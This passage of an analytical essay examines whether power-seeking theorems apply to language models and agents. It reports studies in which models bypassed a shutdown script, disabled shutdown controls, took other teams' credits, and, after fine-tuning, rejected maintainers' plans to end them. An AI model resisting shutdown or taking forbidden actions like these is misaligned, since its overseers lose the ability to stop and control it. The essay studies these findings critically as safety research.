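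In a longer conversation, the user's answers become part of the transition rule. Ofer and Turner argued about such a case, a sales chatbot. Its state is the entire exchange, including anything the bot sends after the customer has closed the window. The bot has the same range of choices at every turn, so every state has equal POWER. Turner accepted this and concluded that the bot has no convergent goals, because nothing that happens in the world can expand or restrict its ability to send text.

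Ofer objected that a bot rewarded for payments might write a message that manipulates the customer into seizing control of other computers. Turner answered that this was a claim about one reward function, not most of them. He also thought Ofer had switched from a model of the text to a model of the physical world. Ofer explained that he had meant the physical world all along, with a state that gives the position of every atom. I think Turner was right about the model of the text, but people worry about the physical world.

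If the customer's departure does end the conversation, staying in it keeps options open, but customers are unpredictable. Suppose a bot can say goodbye, which ends the conversation, or ask a question. After the question, the customer leaves angry 10% of the time, leaves satisfied 10% of the time, and otherwise answers, which lets the bot choose among three closing offers. If the rewards of the six possible endings are independent and uniform, asking is better 70% of the time. But if one ending has a reward of −1 and the others have 0, saying goodbye is strictly better in two of the six cases, asking is strictly better in one, and the other three are ties. As with the robot that slips 1% of the time, the general tendency still holds, but the guarantee for every orbit does not.

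In this description, the reward function is a rating of the reply or the conversation. A user who leaves does not shut down the model, which is probably running in many other conversations at the time.

### Acting through tools

An agent that runs commands, edits files and sends messages can affect whether its own process keeps running, so "shutdown" has its usual meaning. The difficulty is that the agent sees only part of the world. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes such work as a partially observable MDP. The true state sₜ is hidden. The agent receives an observation oₜ, such as the output of a command, and chooses its next action from the history

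hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The policy is therefore a function of text. If a machine is due to shut down at five o'clock but nothing in the history indicates this, the agent's behaviour cannot depend on the shutdown. A real shutdown notice and a fictional one also produce the same behaviour if the histories are identical.

The 2021 theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, so it doesn't apply directly. One repair is to treat the whole history as the state, but histories only grow, so the states again form the branching tree of the token-by-token description. The result then depends on small details of the formal model. Suppose an agent either shuts down or goes on to issue three commands, each with two possible forms. If it stays on, it can produce eight different histories. If shutdown ends the process, it produces only one, so for independent random rewards shutdown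 is best with probability 1/9. But in Turner's analysis of goals about an agent's own actions, an agent that is off goes on "choosing" actions that have no effect. Shutdown then also has eight possible histories, and it is best with probability 1/2. For a language model, counting only one shutdown history seems more natural, because a process that has ended produces no more text.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies best to language models because it does not require full observability. The infinite case that they left open need not arise, because a context window and a disk hold a finite amount of data. The symmetry requirement is harder to meet. Someone would have to show that relabelling the outcomes of a real task, with its particular files, websites and colleagues, changes the agent's choice in the way the definition requires.

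### Training on long tasks

Current training methods make the third description less artificial than it was. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses MDPs and partially observable MDPs to distinguish agent training from earlier reinforcement learning on language models. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), an agent works through many turns in an environment with deterministic transitions and receives a score between 0 and 1 at the end. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent receives a goal in ordinary language, reasons in writing before each action, and earns a reward only for completing the task.

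Such environments are software, so a developer can restore the same starting state thousands of times, and the code determines which actions exist, what they do and when the episode ends. *MDPs are not subjective* is most convincing in this setting because it claims that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the MDP.

Engineers still choose what counts as an action. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a system for training agents, treats everything a model writes in one call as a single action, while other methods treat each token as an action. Both approaches can be used with the same network and task. The best behaviour is then the same if the reward comes only at the end, but the states that the theorem counts are different.

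The terminal state in these environments also usually differs from shutdown in the theorem's sense, because the agent typically ends the episode by submitting its work, and that is where it earns its reward. If a coding agent can submit at any time, submitting immediately leads to one final state, in which the code is unchanged, while working first can lead to a vast number of others. Most reward functions therefore favour doing some work before submitting. Trained agents do this, and it is harmless. The theorem is relevant to safety only if the environment includes someone who can interrupt the agent, which is up to its designers.

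Resetting the environment during training also erases gains that would persist after deployment, such as a hidden copy of the agent's files. An MDP that accurately describes training can therefore leave out much of what makes power useful.

### The prompt as a retargeting parameter

In *AgentGym-RL*, the reward depends on both the instruction and the state, so changing the instruction changes the reward function but not the environment. The instruction therefore resembles the parameter θ in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. If θ is the prompt, p(A | θ) is the probability that a single trained model brings about outcome A when given that prompt.

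This reading would avoid the objection that the theorem describes many training runs, while a developer deploys the product of only one. A deployed model receives a huge number of different prompts, so a result about most prompts would describe a single system.

One can write prompts that fit the theorem. Suppose each prompt assigns 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, in some order, to four outcomes (shutdown and three completed tasks) and asks the model to bring about the outcome with the most points. There are 24 such prompts, and a model that only follows the points avoids shutdown under 18 of them. But training may also have given the model a preference for accepting shutdown that stays the same whichever prompt it gets.

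| Points by which a task must beat shutdown before the model avoids shutdown | Prompts under which it avoids shutdown | Prompts under which it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| it always accepts | 0 | 24 |

A preference worth two points is enough to remove the majority. The last row is Turner and Tadepalli's "stubborn" procedure.

Ordinary instructions resemble permuted rewards much less. "Book a table for two" specifies one outcome and no values for the rest, so the model relies on its training for those. Permuting this instruction by swapping the booked table with the switched-off assistant would produce a request to shut down instead of booking a table. Hardly anyone sends such a request, so the prompts people send do not include all the permuted settings that the theorem requires.

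Most real instructions give a model a reason to keep running. As with the robot that mops floors, that reason comes from what people ask for, not from a count of permutations. Instructions can also contain limits, such as "stop if the tests fail", and developers train models to follow them.

### How far prompts change instrumental behaviour

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested the effect of a short addition to the prompt on six versions of the open model Qwen3, using the 76 tasks that He, Li and colleagues wrote. One addition told the model to put uninterrupted completion of the objective first and preserve its ability to act. The other demanded transparency and compliance with overrides, and forbade behaviour such as deception and resisting shutdown. Another language model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed instrumental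 behaviour. These are the results for the versions with 30 billion parameters.

| Version of Qwen3 | With the first addition | With the second |
|---|---|---|
| Base (pretrained only) | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruct (trained to follow prompts) | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking (trained for longer reasoning) | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The versions with further training responded more strongly to the prompt, which fits Turner and Tadepalli's expectation that more useful systems are easier to redirect. But both additions to the prompt mention the instrumental behaviour itself. A model that keeps itself running because it was prompted to is following instructions, whereas instrumental convergence is about goals that don't include survival or power. Hoscilowicz also reports no results without an addition, so the table doesn't show the model's default behaviour. He warns against reading much into differences of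 a few percentage points.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems to solve. The task did not ask the models to protect themselves. Partway through, they learned that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script and went on to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave this instruction priority over all others.

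Thorstad thinks the original result is unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also cites a follow-up at Google DeepMind in which three leading models stopped resisting once the prompt explained how to let the shutdown happen. Telling the models why they were being shut down had the same effect, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. An agent with a strong final preference for staying on should have resisted more when it learned this, so the results are more consistent with ambiguous instructions than with a drive to survive.

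The wording that companies actually use in prompts seems to matter less. Elstner, who tested for scheming in four realistic settings with Mia Hopman and others, reports scheming rates near zero without special prompting, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 3% in one setting. Passages written to encourage agency and pursuit of goals could produce high rates, but passages from the prompts of real agent products rarely did.

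*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the situation as well as the wording. It gave ten models seven tasks at a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling the controls that were about to shut down a machine. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), though the rate depended heavily on the conditions.

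| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless for the task | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

This is the best evidence that language models sometimes do such things *because* they are useful. When the shortcut was allowed, making it useless almost eliminated its use. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. The last row also counts against treating the prompt as the model's whole reward function. An agent that cared only about the stated task would have taken the shortcut whenever it could, but most runs ended with the task unfinished.

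Models also responded differently to identical prompts and environments. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. In a follow-up with the Gemini models on three blocked tasks, reminding them of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. Several of the shortcuts have little to do with power, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

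The wider evidence is still thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

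### Which ending counts as shutdown

In the robot's building there is one robot and one Off state. A language model may run as thousands of processes with the same weights, so ending one process, deleting the weights and replacing the model's objective are different events. To apply the theorem, we have to specify which of these events puts the agent in the state it can't leave.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that training can change which of these events a model resists. They fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues in which "I" referred to one of five things: the weights, the running process, the model family, the objective or the preferences. There were 1,200 dialogues for each. The dialogues stated what the model is and when it would cease to exist, but contained no wishes or value judgements. They then described a maintainer's plan to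 end one of the five things and asked the model whether to approve it.

| What "I" refers to | Increase in rejections of a plan to end it |
|---|---|
| Running process | 52 percentage points |
| Weights | 45 |
| Model family | 27 |
| Preferences | 24 |
| Objective | 8 |

In 14 of the 20 other combinations, the models rejected the plan less often than before, so they had not become more protective in general. The training had redirected their resistance, which is a kind of retargeting done by training rather than by a user's prompt. These were choices in written scenarios, so they may not predict what an agent would do with real access to its own weights.

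Models trained to identify with their weights also approved a plan to shut down their deployment and delete its weights 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% if an unrelated model would. Whether the same shutdown counts as an ending for these models therefore depends on whether a copy is running elsewhere.
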